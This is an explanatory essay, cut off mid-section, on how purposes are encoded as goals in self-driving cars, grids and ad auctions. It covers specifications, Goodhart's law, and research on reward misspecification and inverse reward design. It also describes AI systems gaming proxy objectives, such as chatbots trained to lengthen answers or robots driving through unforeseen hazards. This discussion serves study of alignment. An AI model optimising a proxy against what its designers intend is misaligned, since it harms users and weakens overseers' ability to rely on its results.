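# Translating purposes into engineered goals in self-driving cars, smart grids and ad targeting

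## How a purpose becomes something a machine can act on

Self-driving cars, electricity grids and online advertising systems make many decisions by calculation, without a person approving each one. People build these systems for a purpose, an outcome they want and can state in ordinary words, such as passengers arriving unharmed, the power supply releasing less carbon dioxide, or an advertisement reaching someone it can help or persuade. A brake controller or an auction program cannot compute with such a statement, so engineers replace it with something narrower, the encoded goal, which can be a quantity, rule, threshold or price.

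### From "drive safely" to a braking command

If a car's purpose is to drive safely on a motorway, an engineer working on the software that follows other traffic might turn part of that purpose into the goal of staying at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front. The figure comes from advice to human drivers. Oxfordshire County Council's *Don't drive too close* explains it as the time a driver needs to think about braking and then brake. Radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and wheel sensors measure the car's own speed. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time gap. At 30 metres per second (about 67 mph), two seconds is 60 metres.

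The time gap is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people want. Because the proxy alone does not determine when the car should brake, the engineer also writes a specification, a full statement of how the machine must behave in terms of what it can sense and do. One line might require the software to command braking within a tenth of a second whenever the measured gap falls below two seconds. Jackson (1997) argues in *The meaning of requirements* that every specification should reduce to lines stating that, whenever some condition is true, the machine must either cause an event within a set time or not permit it. The condition may depend only on past interactions between the machine and its surroundings, and the event must be one that the machine controls.

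The engineer also has to decide how firmly the gap binds. One option is an objective function, a formula that gives each possible outcome a number to make as large or as small as possible. Suppose the car adds up a cost for each plan:

cost = *w*₁ × (seconds by which the gap falls short) + *w*₂ × (seconds of delay)

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each term counts relative to the other. Plan A closes the gap to 1.8 seconds and loses no time, while plan B keeps the full two seconds and arrives one second later. With weights of 10 and 1, plan A has a penalty of 2 and plan B has a penalty of 1, so the car chooses plan B. Lowering the first weight to 4 reduces plan A's penalty to 0.8, so the car chooses plan A. Designers can instead make the two-second gap a constraint, a condition that must hold regardless of the objective function, which rules out plan A at any weighting. In *Bringing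 AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) draws a similar distinction between goals that a system must maintain all the time, such as avoiding collisions, and goals that it reaches and sets aside, such as finishing a parking manoeuvre. A car needs both, because constraints alone would not get it to its destination.

### The layers of the three systems

All three systems split the work into layers, with slow, general decisions at the top and fast, narrow ones at the bottom. *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinto, 2023) describes this pattern in building controls, where a supervisory controller sets targets for the cooling equipment based on occupancy and time of day, and local controllers keep each zone at its target.

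In a car, the route planner first searches a map for the best path to the destination. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) notes that it works independently of what other road users are doing at that moment. A behaviour layer then deals with traffic rules and other vehicles. In the architecture described in *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), this layer picks a position and speed about five seconds ahead, and a motion planner computes a trajectory to reach them. Another component can change the trajectory to avoid a collision, usually by slowing the car. The controller at the bottom turns the result into commands for the steering wheel, throttle and brakes. The two-second gap belongs in the middle of this stack and the braking command at the bottom. Some developers instead train one large network to do most of these tasks, which leaves no separate layer where the gap can be specified,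 though Sifakis reports growing interest in modular designs.

In a grid with a wholesale market, the operator runs a dispatch calculation every few minutes to select the cheapest set of power stations that can meet demand without overloading a line. A utility or retailer bases its tariff on its costs, with a lower price after midnight, for instance, and the controller in a home battery or car charger schedules charging for the cheaper hours. The aim of cutting carbon affects the charger only if somebody has built it into the price or sent a separate signal.

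In advertising, the advertiser chooses a campaign goal, such as purchases on its website. Each time a person opens a page, a model predicts how likely that person is to respond, and an auction commonly multiplies that probability by what the advertiser will pay per response. If an advertiser offers $20 per purchase and the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that the person will buy, the advertiser's bid in the auction is two cents.

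| System | Layer | What people fix there | Who usually fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Route planner | Destination; cost of each road in time, distance or energy | Passenger; map or car company |
| Car | Behaviour and motion planner | Following gap; weights on delay and comfort | Manufacturer, within legal limits |
| Car | Controller | Braking force for a given error in speed | Control engineers at the manufacturer or a supplier |
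| Grid | Market dispatch | Cost to minimise; limits on lines | Grid operator, under a regulator's rules |
| Grid | Tariff | Price per kilowatt-hour, hour by hour | Utility or retailer, often with a regulator's approval |
| Grid | Device controller | Price threshold; time by which to finish charging | Device maker; owner |
| Advertising | Campaign goal | Response to pay for; budget | Advertiser, from the platform's menu |
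| Advertising | Response prediction | Event that the model predicts | Platform's engineers |
| Advertising | Auction | Formula that ranks the bids | Platform |

The people who hold the purpose mostly influence only the top layer. Passengers choose a destination but almost never a following distance. For automated lane-keeping systems, which hold a car in its lane without the driver steering, an international regulation sets the minimum. UN Regulation 157, as reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria, calculates it by multiplying the car's speed by a minimum time gap, which a table gives for each speed. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The time gap and the reference braking rate must be compatible for a car to stop in time, but they come from different sets of rules. In minutes from February 2021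 on GlobalAutoRegs, the Korean expert on the UN working party noted that traffic rules governed the time gaps, while the reference braking rates came from another UN regulation.

### What must be true for the encoding to work

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the standard account of that fit in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve. Zave recalls that the two of them felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic matters better. Their framework keeps three kinds of statement apart, and University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary taken from the paper, gives short definitions. A requirement describes the world as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. A domain assumption describes the world as it is without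 the machine or in spite of it. A specification is something that programmers can implement directly and that supports the requirement. Jackson writes the relation between them as

*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

where *E* stands for the assumptions about the environment, *S* for the specification and *R* for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that *R* follows by reasoning from *E* and *S*, with no further facts about the world.

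Jackson's example is a lift. The software switches the motor off when a sensor comes on, 8.25 inches below the floor. The lift is known to coast upwards another 8 inches, so it stops a quarter of an inch short, which is close enough to level. If the shaft were refitted so that the lift coasted 12 inches, the same program would leave passengers facing a step, even though every line of it was still correct.

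For the car the three parts look like this:

- *R*: the car does not run into the vehicle in front.
- *S*: whenever the measured gap is below two seconds, command braking.
- *E*: the measured gap is the true gap; a braking command slows the car; a car two seconds behind has room to stop.

The last assumption matters more than it appears to. Oxfordshire County Council gives a stopping distance of 96 metres at 70 mph on a dry road, but a car at that speed covers only about 63 metres in two seconds. The two-second rule works because the vehicle in front normally needs distance to stop too. If that vehicle hits a fallen tree and stops dead, a two-second gap is too short even in perfect weather.

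### A wrong requirement, a false assumption, a broken specification

The relation separates three failures that look alike from the roadside.

The requirement itself may be wrong, and better code cannot fix that because the code already does what was asked. "Do not run into the vehicle in front" leaves out cyclists, pedestrians and the driver behind. A car that restored its gap immediately whenever another vehicle cut in would brake hard in dense traffic and risk being hit from behind. Regulation 157 allows for this by requiring the car to recover its distance at the next opportunity after a cut-in, without harsh braking unless an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example, in which a car programmed to treat safe driving as always giving way may never turn at a busy junction.

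An icy road makes an assumption false. If both cars start at speed *v*, the follower begins to brake after a delay *t*, and the follower and leader slow at rates *a*₁ and *a*₂, then a follower with the weaker brakes needs a gap of

*vt* + *v*²/2*a*₁ − *v*²/2*a*₂

Two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The follower brakes after a one-second delay and slows at 7 metres per second squared, while the leader slows at 9. On a dry road the follower needs a gap of about 26 metres to avoid a collision, and the two-second rule gives it 40. If ice cuts both braking rates to a tenth, the follower needs 83 metres but still has only 40, so it hits the car in front. Its software has met the specification at every instant, so a test of the software alone would find no fault. *Tailgating and how to avoid it*, from National Highways, which runs England's motorways, tells drivers to leave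 up to ten times the gap on ice. At this speed that is 400 metres, enough to stop even for a stationary obstacle.

A false assumption contributed to two deaths when a Lufthansa aircraft overran the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) explains the accident using a simplified version of the software's logic. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft on the ground but is dangerous in the air, so the designers wanted it available only on the runway. Software cannot sense "on the runway" directly, so it relied on pulses from the turning wheels, on the assumption that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving along the runway. The aircraft touched down lightly on a wet surface, the computer failed to detect the landing, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. Easterbrook notes that several other factors contributed to the accident.

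A car can fail the same way in a much more ordinary situation. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a controller that releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. Starting the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the brake can release when nobody means to move.

In the remaining case, the machine violates its specification. The gap falls to 1.5 seconds but the machine doesn't send a braking command, perhaps because a programmer confused two units or another task delayed the processor. Testing is good at finding such errors. Jackson counts the faults in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, among these relatively straightforward programming errors.

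Whether a failure counts as a false assumption or a broken specification depends on where engineers draw the machine's boundary. Mud on the radar makes an assumption false if the machine is only the software, but it makes the machine break its specification if the machine includes the sensors. Van Lamsweerde suggests starting with a wide boundary and narrowing it later in the project. This is sensible, but it means two teams can blame each other for the same crash.

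### Why engineers fix goals at low levels

Despite these risks, there are reasons to fix a goal at as low a level as a time gap. The most obvious is speed, since a brake controller has only a fraction of a second to act, which is too little time to reconsider what safety means. Pinto adds that control laws rely on short-term predictions, which are fairly accurate, while plans with longer horizons rely on much less certain ones.

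Low-level goals are also easier to test. An inspector with a test track and a radar log can tell whether a car kept its gap. Easterbrook argues that checking a program against a precise specification can be wholly objective and even automatic, whereas checking whether the specification suits the real world always involves judgement. Shen and colleagues make a related point about regulation, that a requirement will not protect anyone if nobody can check it.

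A specification also allows a division of labour that large projects could hardly run without. Jackson observes that it lets programmers work without studying tyres or weather, and lets specialists in those subjects work without reading code.

Legal accountability also favors numbers, because an approval authority or a court can hold a company to a definite figure. This matters more as responsibility shifts from the driver to the manufacturer. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, states in *ALKS*, its page on lane-keeping systems, that the driver is ultimately responsible when using assistance systems and the manufacturer is ultimately responsible for fully automated driving.

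These are good reasons, but a programmer who needs to know only *S* is poorly placed to notice when *E* stops being true. A human driver who felt the wheels slip would drop back without consulting a rule. With an automated car, someone has to anticipate ice, and methods for refining goals exist largely to make people consider such conditions in advance.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described the general problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Writing about programs that had learned to beat their own programmers at draughts, he worried about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete. He warned that anyone using such a machine needs to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what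 people actually want and not just something that resembles it. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier, even though every machine in the factory meets its specification. The number of bottles was a fair proxy for the owner's profit only while customers were still buying. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target, covers many failures of this sort.

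## Why optimising a partial goal can damage what it leaves out

Wiener's factory owner goes bankrupt because customers stop buying, a change outside the factory. Optimising a proxy far enough can also do harm when the world doesn't change. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out the conditions under which this happens.

### When more speed leaves less value

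In one model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine changes the world on that person's behalf. The person benefits when any attribute increases, but the machine's objective function covers only some of them. The attributes depend on shared resources, so once the machine has used up any spare resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

Suppose a delivery car has 100 units of effort to divide between speed and care, and its owner values the result as

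value = √speed + √care

The square roots mean that each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The car's objective function contains speed alone.

| Speed | Care | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Raising speed from 20 to 50 increases the value to the owner from 13.4 to 14.1. At 80, value is back to 13.4, and at 100 it is lower than with any mixture of speed and care. At the start, an extra unit of speed adds about 0.11 to value, while losing the unit of care it replaces subtracts only 0.06. Losing the last unit of care subtracts 1.00, while the speed that replaces it adds 0.05.

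An engineer who tested the car at speeds of 20, 30, 40 and 50 would see value rise each time, and would have no sign that the next 50 units do harm. If the engineer measured only speed, progress would look steady all the way to 100. Early success with a proxy therefore does not show that more optimisation is safe. A better optimiser makes matters worse here because it reaches 100 sooner.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the machine settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends at its lowest possible level. If any care were left, the machine could convert a little of it into speed and score higher, so it would not have settled yet. This need not be a disaster, because if something outside the objective kept care from falling below 45, the car would stop at a speed of 55, very close to the best mixture.

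Their main theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. For any chosen level of value, however low, a state is acceptable if it is feasible and worth at least that much. The theorem requires the set of acceptable states to be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth too little. Some acceptable state then has the highest proxy score. If an ignored attribute still has room to fall in that state, the machine can take a little more from it and raise the proxy further. The new state outscores every acceptable one, so it must be unacceptable, and a machine that keeps raising the proxy towards its limit ends up in such states. Diminishing returns like those in the square roots help to make the set compact. The car's loss stops at a value of 10 only because care cannot fall below zero.

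Choosing a different proxy does not help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also modelled a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They had the machine maximise each possible pair of these four goals, and every time total value eventually fell below its starting level.

The NeurIPS review page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records doubts about how far the results apply to current systems and how transparent their conditions are. The first doubt is fair, because the theorem describes a limit and does not show how soon the damage begins. Real systems also have slack, so a badly tuned car might become both smoother and more economical before any trade-off appears. Constraints such as a minimum following gap also limit the damage to some of what the objective leaves out.

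The model also suggests two repairs. If the machine can hold every unlisted attribute constant, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when value does, but someone has to build a machine that can do this without being told what those attributes are. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy to name whichever attributes are currently worth most per unit of resource. For the delivery car, that means rewarding speed at 20 but not at 50. This second repair is guaranteed to work only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

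### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation about monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated Goodhart's law and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law.

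Regressional Goodhart arises because the proxy matches the goal imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is often not the best player. This variant seems the easiest to correct, since a statistician who knows how unreliable a score is can discount it accordingly.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but stops tracking it beyond that range, as speed does above 50. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate, because the change can be sharp and appears only when the system pushes the proxy further than before.

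Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with a goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of the length of a chatbot's answers. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a scoring model may learn to favour length, and training the chatbot against that model then produces longer answers that are no better. Careful drivers seldom brake hard because they notice hazards early. Penalising a self-driving car for hard braking would not make it detect hazards any earlier, and might make it brake too gently when it needed to stop quickly.

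*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines the last variant, adversarial Goodhart, as involving someone who games the measure. For example, a website owner who is paid per click can run a program that clicks on the advertisements. Discounting for noise will not stop the owner, who can add more clicks, so an engineer needs to know which mechanism is at work before choosing a remedy.

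In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which case applies depends on how likely very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are. If these are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors in the measure, so a system that searches for high scores will find those errors.

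### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Employers have long dealt with workers who do what the contract pays for and neglect the rest. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one because drafters cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Similarly, designers of reward functions cannot foresee every situation, engineering time is expensive, and for some outcomes no known method can supply a usable reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

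If an objective has to be incomplete, the designer must choose a good incomplete one. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying more for a task that is easy to measure draws effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. A school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, because a bonus for scores would reward drilling for the test at the expense of creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this result to self-driving cars. Designers can fairly reliably reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but have much more trouble rewarding it for accommodating other drivers. They may therefore need to reward fast arrival less strongly than they could.

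Law and custom fill gaps in human contracts, but a reward function has no such backing. Suppose a removal worker is paid per box and a vase is in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks around it because law and custom supply an implied term, and breaking the vase could mean paying for it or losing the job. A robot rewarded per box and trained in an empty room drives straight through the vase. A general rule to disturb as little as possible would not solve the problem, since the boxes might hold medical equipment that patients need urgently enough to justify breaking the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the reward function, though they offer this as a research programme, not a working method.

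### Machines that stay uncertain about their objective

Another response is to change how the machine uses an incomplete objective. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, but only for the conditions the designer had in mind. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer wrote the reward for clear weather. That reward is weak evidence of how the designer would want the car to handle ice.

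The software considers many candidates for the true reward. For each candidate *w*, it calculates how likely the designer would have been to write the actual reward *r*:

P(*r* given *w*) ∝ exp(β × expected value, judged by *w*, of the behaviour that *r* produces in training)

The number β sets how competent the software assumes the designer to be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the probability of each candidate reward. If the training roads had no ice, a reward that penalises driving fast on ice and one that ignores ice would have produced the same behaviour, so the evidence doesn't favour either. A cautious planner samples the likely candidates and chooses the route whose lowest score across them is highest.

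Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot crossing a grid of dirt and grass towards a target. In the harder version, the designer's reward gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten and the robot had no detector for. A robot that optimised the reward as written often drove into the lava, while one that treated the reward as uncertain mostly avoided it when working from raw sensor readings. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into the familiar types. The first robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the second because it had to infer the reward from squares that were already classified. A car's perception software could similarly hide a novel hazard if it forces every object into a known class.

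The method assumes that the designer's reward works well in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the software must also have a model of the training environment and the set of rewards the designer chose from. The true reward, or something close to it, has to be among the candidates. Caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

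*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot share the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot isn't given a written reward, so it has to infer the reward from the person's actions, which gives the person a reason to teach it.

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items as a demonstration, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person loses 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes.

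This assumes that the person knows θ, that θ doesn't change, and that both players start from the same probabilities. Calculating the best joint strategy also assumes that the two can coordinate perfectly, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues call infeasible in reality. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger games, including one about cooking, but described the work as still far from handling the real world.

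### What is a road for?

Both methods assume that there is a true reward to find. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote both papers, turned that idea into three general principles in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

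In the Berkeley dissertation *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, Gilbert (2021) admires cooperative inverse reinforcement learning but argues that "purpose is not something we put into tools". In Gilbert's view, people work out what they want by using tools. Gilbert separates uncertainty, where an answer exists and a machine could learn it, from indeterminacy, where people have not yet settled on a standard and there is nothing to learn.

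It seems that a self-driving car could learn much of what roads are for by watching how people behave. Drivers slow down near schools and stop for people on crossings, and Gilbert grants that most people understand stop signs as a way of keeping them safe in public, not of speeding up traffic.

It is harder to determine whether people should be able to walk freely across a street. Gilbert points out that the idea of a jaywalker appeared only after cars had changed roads about a century ago. Before then, observing people could not have revealed what they thought of jaywalking. Today, a pedestrian who waits at the kerb shows that she doesn't want to be hit, but not whether she would like the street closed to cars. Self-driving fleets could reopen the question by making it safe to cross without looking, or by becoming so convenient that few people walk.

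A defender of Russell can reply that people do have preferences about whole cities, and that votes, surveys and decisions to move house are evidence of them. That would be enough if the preferences stayed the same while the machine learned them. But Gilbert has the better argument on this question, because the game treats those preferences, θ, as fixed, while cars changed what people expected of streets and self-driving cars may do so again.

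Gilbert's account is less helpful to an engineer who has to set a following gap this year. Gilbert wants vehicle designers, transport planners and public utilities commissions to deliberate about different parts of the system, and suggests measures for judging fleets, but their deliberations must still produce numbers that a car can use. Learning from behaviour suits purposes that people already share and act on. When a new machine changes the options people have, somebody has to make a decision and be ready to revisit it.

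### The operator's goals and society's

In one of Gilbert's cases, the operator of a self-driving fleet that serves a suburb wants to extend its routes to the shops downtown, and planners fear that this will disrupt buses that low-income commuters depend on. The conflict would remain even if everyone's preferences were known. The fleet could learn exactly what its operator and passengers want and still leave the bus riders stranded.

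Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned when it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In one version, Mark is dismayed because he set too narrow a goal and got a side effect he did not want. In the other, he learns of the polarisation but carries on. A machine that learned Mark's preferences perfectly would solve the problem only in the first version.

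Society's goals are also harder to state than an operator's. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no consistent ranking to encode. Korinek and Balwit therefore say a system should follow only the rankings on which people generally agree. Almost everyone would rather a car arrived late than killed a pedestrian, and designers can make that preference a constraint. People don't agree in this way on how much of a street should go to buses, and Korinek and Balwit leave such disputes to politics and regulation.

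Governments can impose the agreed norms on operators, for example through liability or taxes, or directly on the systems. The minimum gap in UN Regulation 157 applies directly to the lane-keeping system, whatever the owner would prefer. Korinek and Balwit argue that direct rules help both when an operator ignores social norms and when a well-meaning one makes mistakes. Direct rules can also be easier to check, since it is simpler to test a lending algorithm for bias than to test individual loan officers.

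For simplicity, Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, though they note that these may be different parties. In online advertising, the advertiser and the platform share that role, and the person who sees the ad has no part in it.

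## Choosing what an ad targeting system should predict

When an advertiser pays for purchases, the platform looks for people likely to buy. It can easily count the sales that follow an ad, but it can't directly see which of them the ad caused.

### How the auction picks an ad

On Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, an advertiser starts by choosing a business objective, an audience and the content of the ad. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, a developer guide updated in June 2026, a separate setting called the optimisation goal determines who gets the ad, and the objective has no direct effect on the bid. For example, an advertiser whose objective is app installs can set the optimisation goal to reach and spend about $10 for a thousand different people to see the ad in a day. Another with the same objective can set the goal to installs and spend $10 on each install.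 The software looks for people who are likely to install the app only in the second case. The two campaigns share an objective, which is close to a statement of purpose, but have different encoded goals.

The advertiser also sets a budget, which affects the bids. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes how LinkedIn calculates a bid from the money remaining, the size of the audience and any cost limit. LinkedIn has too many campaigns to run its most demanding models on all of them, so it narrows them down in stages.

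For the final choice, Instagram's help page on machine learning in its ads lists three ingredients. The first is the advertiser's bid. The second is the estimated action rate, meaning how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants. The third is a quality score, which draws on how often people hide the ad and on signs of clickbait. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) adds that the auction multiplies the first two and then takes quality into account. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) writes this as

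total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The ad with the highest total value wins. Suppose three ads compete for one place in someone's feed, and the quality scores are in cents so that the two terms can be added.

| Ad | Bid | Estimated action rate | Bid × rate | Quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food supplement | $40 per purchase | 0.05% | 2.0¢ | 0.1¢ | 2.1¢ |
| Running shoes | $20 per purchase | 0.10% | 2.0¢ | 0.3¢ | 2.3¢ |
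| Language app | $4 per install | 0.40% | 1.6¢ | 0.8¢ | 2.4¢ |

The language app wins, although the supplement company bid ten times as much. The app pays less than its full bid, because Facebook uses a modified second-price auction. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) explains that the winner of such an auction pays only the minimum it needed to win. The app had to beat 2.3 cents and its quality score contributed 0.8 cents, so it pays 1.5 cents, or $3.75 per expected install.

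Quality is the only one of the three terms that reflects whether the viewer wanted to see the ad. Platforms have a commercial reason to include it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that people who see too many ads, or upsetting or dull ones, may stop browsing, which leaves fewer ad slots to sell later.

### The customer who would have bought anyway

Now suppose the shoe company can reach two people. Person A is a regular customer whose probability of buying is 10% if she sees the ad and 9.5% if she doesn't. Person B barely knows the brand, and his probabilities are 2% and 0.5%. The ad's incremental effect on each person is the difference between that person's two probabilities.

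| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Buys after seeing the ad | 10% | 2% |
| Buys without seeing it | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Incremental effect | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Bid at $20 per predicted purchase | $2.00 | $0.40 |
| Bid at $20 per incremental purchase | $0.10 | $0.30 |

A system that ranks people by how likely they are to buy chooses A, although the ad raises B's chance of buying by three times as much. If the company shows the ad to a thousand people like A, it will record 100 purchases, but 95 of them would have happened without the ad. A thousand people like B will make 20 purchases, and the ad causes 15 of them. If the company paid its full bid every time, each sale caused by the ad would cost $400 among the As and about $27 among the Bs. The As would still look better in its campaign report, which would list five times as many sales for them at the same $20 each.

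The system predicts the wrong quantity, which makes this a case of causal Goodhart. A more accurate model would not help, because the predictions of 10% and 2% are already exactly right.

Targeting predicted buyers does less damage when few people would buy without the ad. If nobody would, the predicted probability of purchase would equal the ad's incremental effect. A start-up with no customers therefore loses less by this method than a well-known brand does. The mistake costs the most in campaigns aimed at people who have already visited the shop's website. Such campaigns are common because these people are so likely to buy.

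### What happened when eBay switched off its ads

eBay had many customers like person A. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis ran experiments on the ads it bought beside search results, and published them in 2015 as *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. The first experiment concerned searches that contained the company's own name. In March 2012 eBay stopped buying those ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but kept them on Google as a comparison. About 99.5% of the clicks it gave up came back through the ordinary unpaid links. People who typed "eBay" into a search box were already on their way there, and eBay had been paying for visits it could have had for nothing.

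The second experiment covered product searches that didn't include eBay's name. For 60 days eBay switched off its Google ads in about 30% of US media markets and compared sales there with sales in markets where the ads continued. The ads raised sales by an estimated 0.66%, too little to distinguish from zero. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis estimated a return of more than 4,000% on the ads when they related spending to sales in the ordinary data, ignoring the experiment. Their estimate from the experiment was −63%, a loss of 63 cents on every dollar spent.

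The average for the national campaign combined different effects on different customers, as in the example of the two shoe customers. The ads did persuade new users and people who seldom bought anything on eBay. But most of the money went on clicks by frequent buyers, whose purchases the ads did not change.

eBay was unusually famous, however, and its unpaid links appeared on the same page as its ads. A small shop that stopped advertising might vanish from the results altogether, so the −63% says little about other companies. The gap between the two estimates matters more generally, because any company that relies on ordinary sales data could make the same error.

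### 663 experiments on Facebook

Facebook was a harder test because its ads reach people who are not searching for anything, and because it has far more data about them than a shop does. Gordon and colleagues examined 663 experiments that advertisers ran there between November 2019 and March 2020, which included about 7.9 billion user observations.

The experiments used Conversion Lift, a Facebook product that randomly divides the target audience into a test group and a control group. The control group held 10% of the people in the median experiment. The ad enters auctions for both groups. When it wins an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook shows the runner-up ad instead, so that person sees what they would have seen without the campaign. Gordon and colleagues used the difference between the groups to calculate the lift, the percentage by which the ads raised the rate of purchases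 or other actions among people who saw them.

They then set the control groups aside and tried to get the same answers from the test groups alone, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. They compared people who saw the ad with those who didn't, who made up 23% of the test group in the median experiment. One method, propensity score matching, estimates how likely each person was to see the ad and compares people with similar chances. The other, double machine learning, also predicts who will buy and uses both predictions to correct the comparison. Both methods could use more than 5,000 pieces of information per user, including Facebook's own estimated action rates.

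| Median lift | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, mostly purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A lift of 5% means people who saw the ads made 105 purchases for every 100 they would have made without them. An advertiser who trusted the better of the two methods would have believed they made 124. The double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in about three quarters of cases.

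The methods failed because seeing an ad on Facebook is far from random. People who visit the site often are more active elsewhere online and more likely to buy, and the delivery system keeps updating its predictions and directing ads to likely buyers. Gordon and colleagues think better models would not solve this. An analyst would need a record of the information the system had at each auction, and Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day without keeping such records. The methods had smaller errors in campaigns that looked for new customers than in those aimed at people who already knew the advertiser.

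An earlier set of 15 experiments gave similar results. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, report that in half of them the estimated rise in purchases was wrong by a factor of three, whichever method they used. The larger sample contains only big campaigns, each with at least a million people in the test group, by advertisers who had chosen to experiment. Its results are also averages for each campaign, so they don't show how often a ranking by predicted purchase selects the wrong individuals. eBay's breakdown by type of customer is more informative on that question.

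### Paying for the difference

The obvious repair is to have the system predict the incremental effect and bid on that:

bid = value of a sale × (chance of buying with the ad − chance of buying without it)

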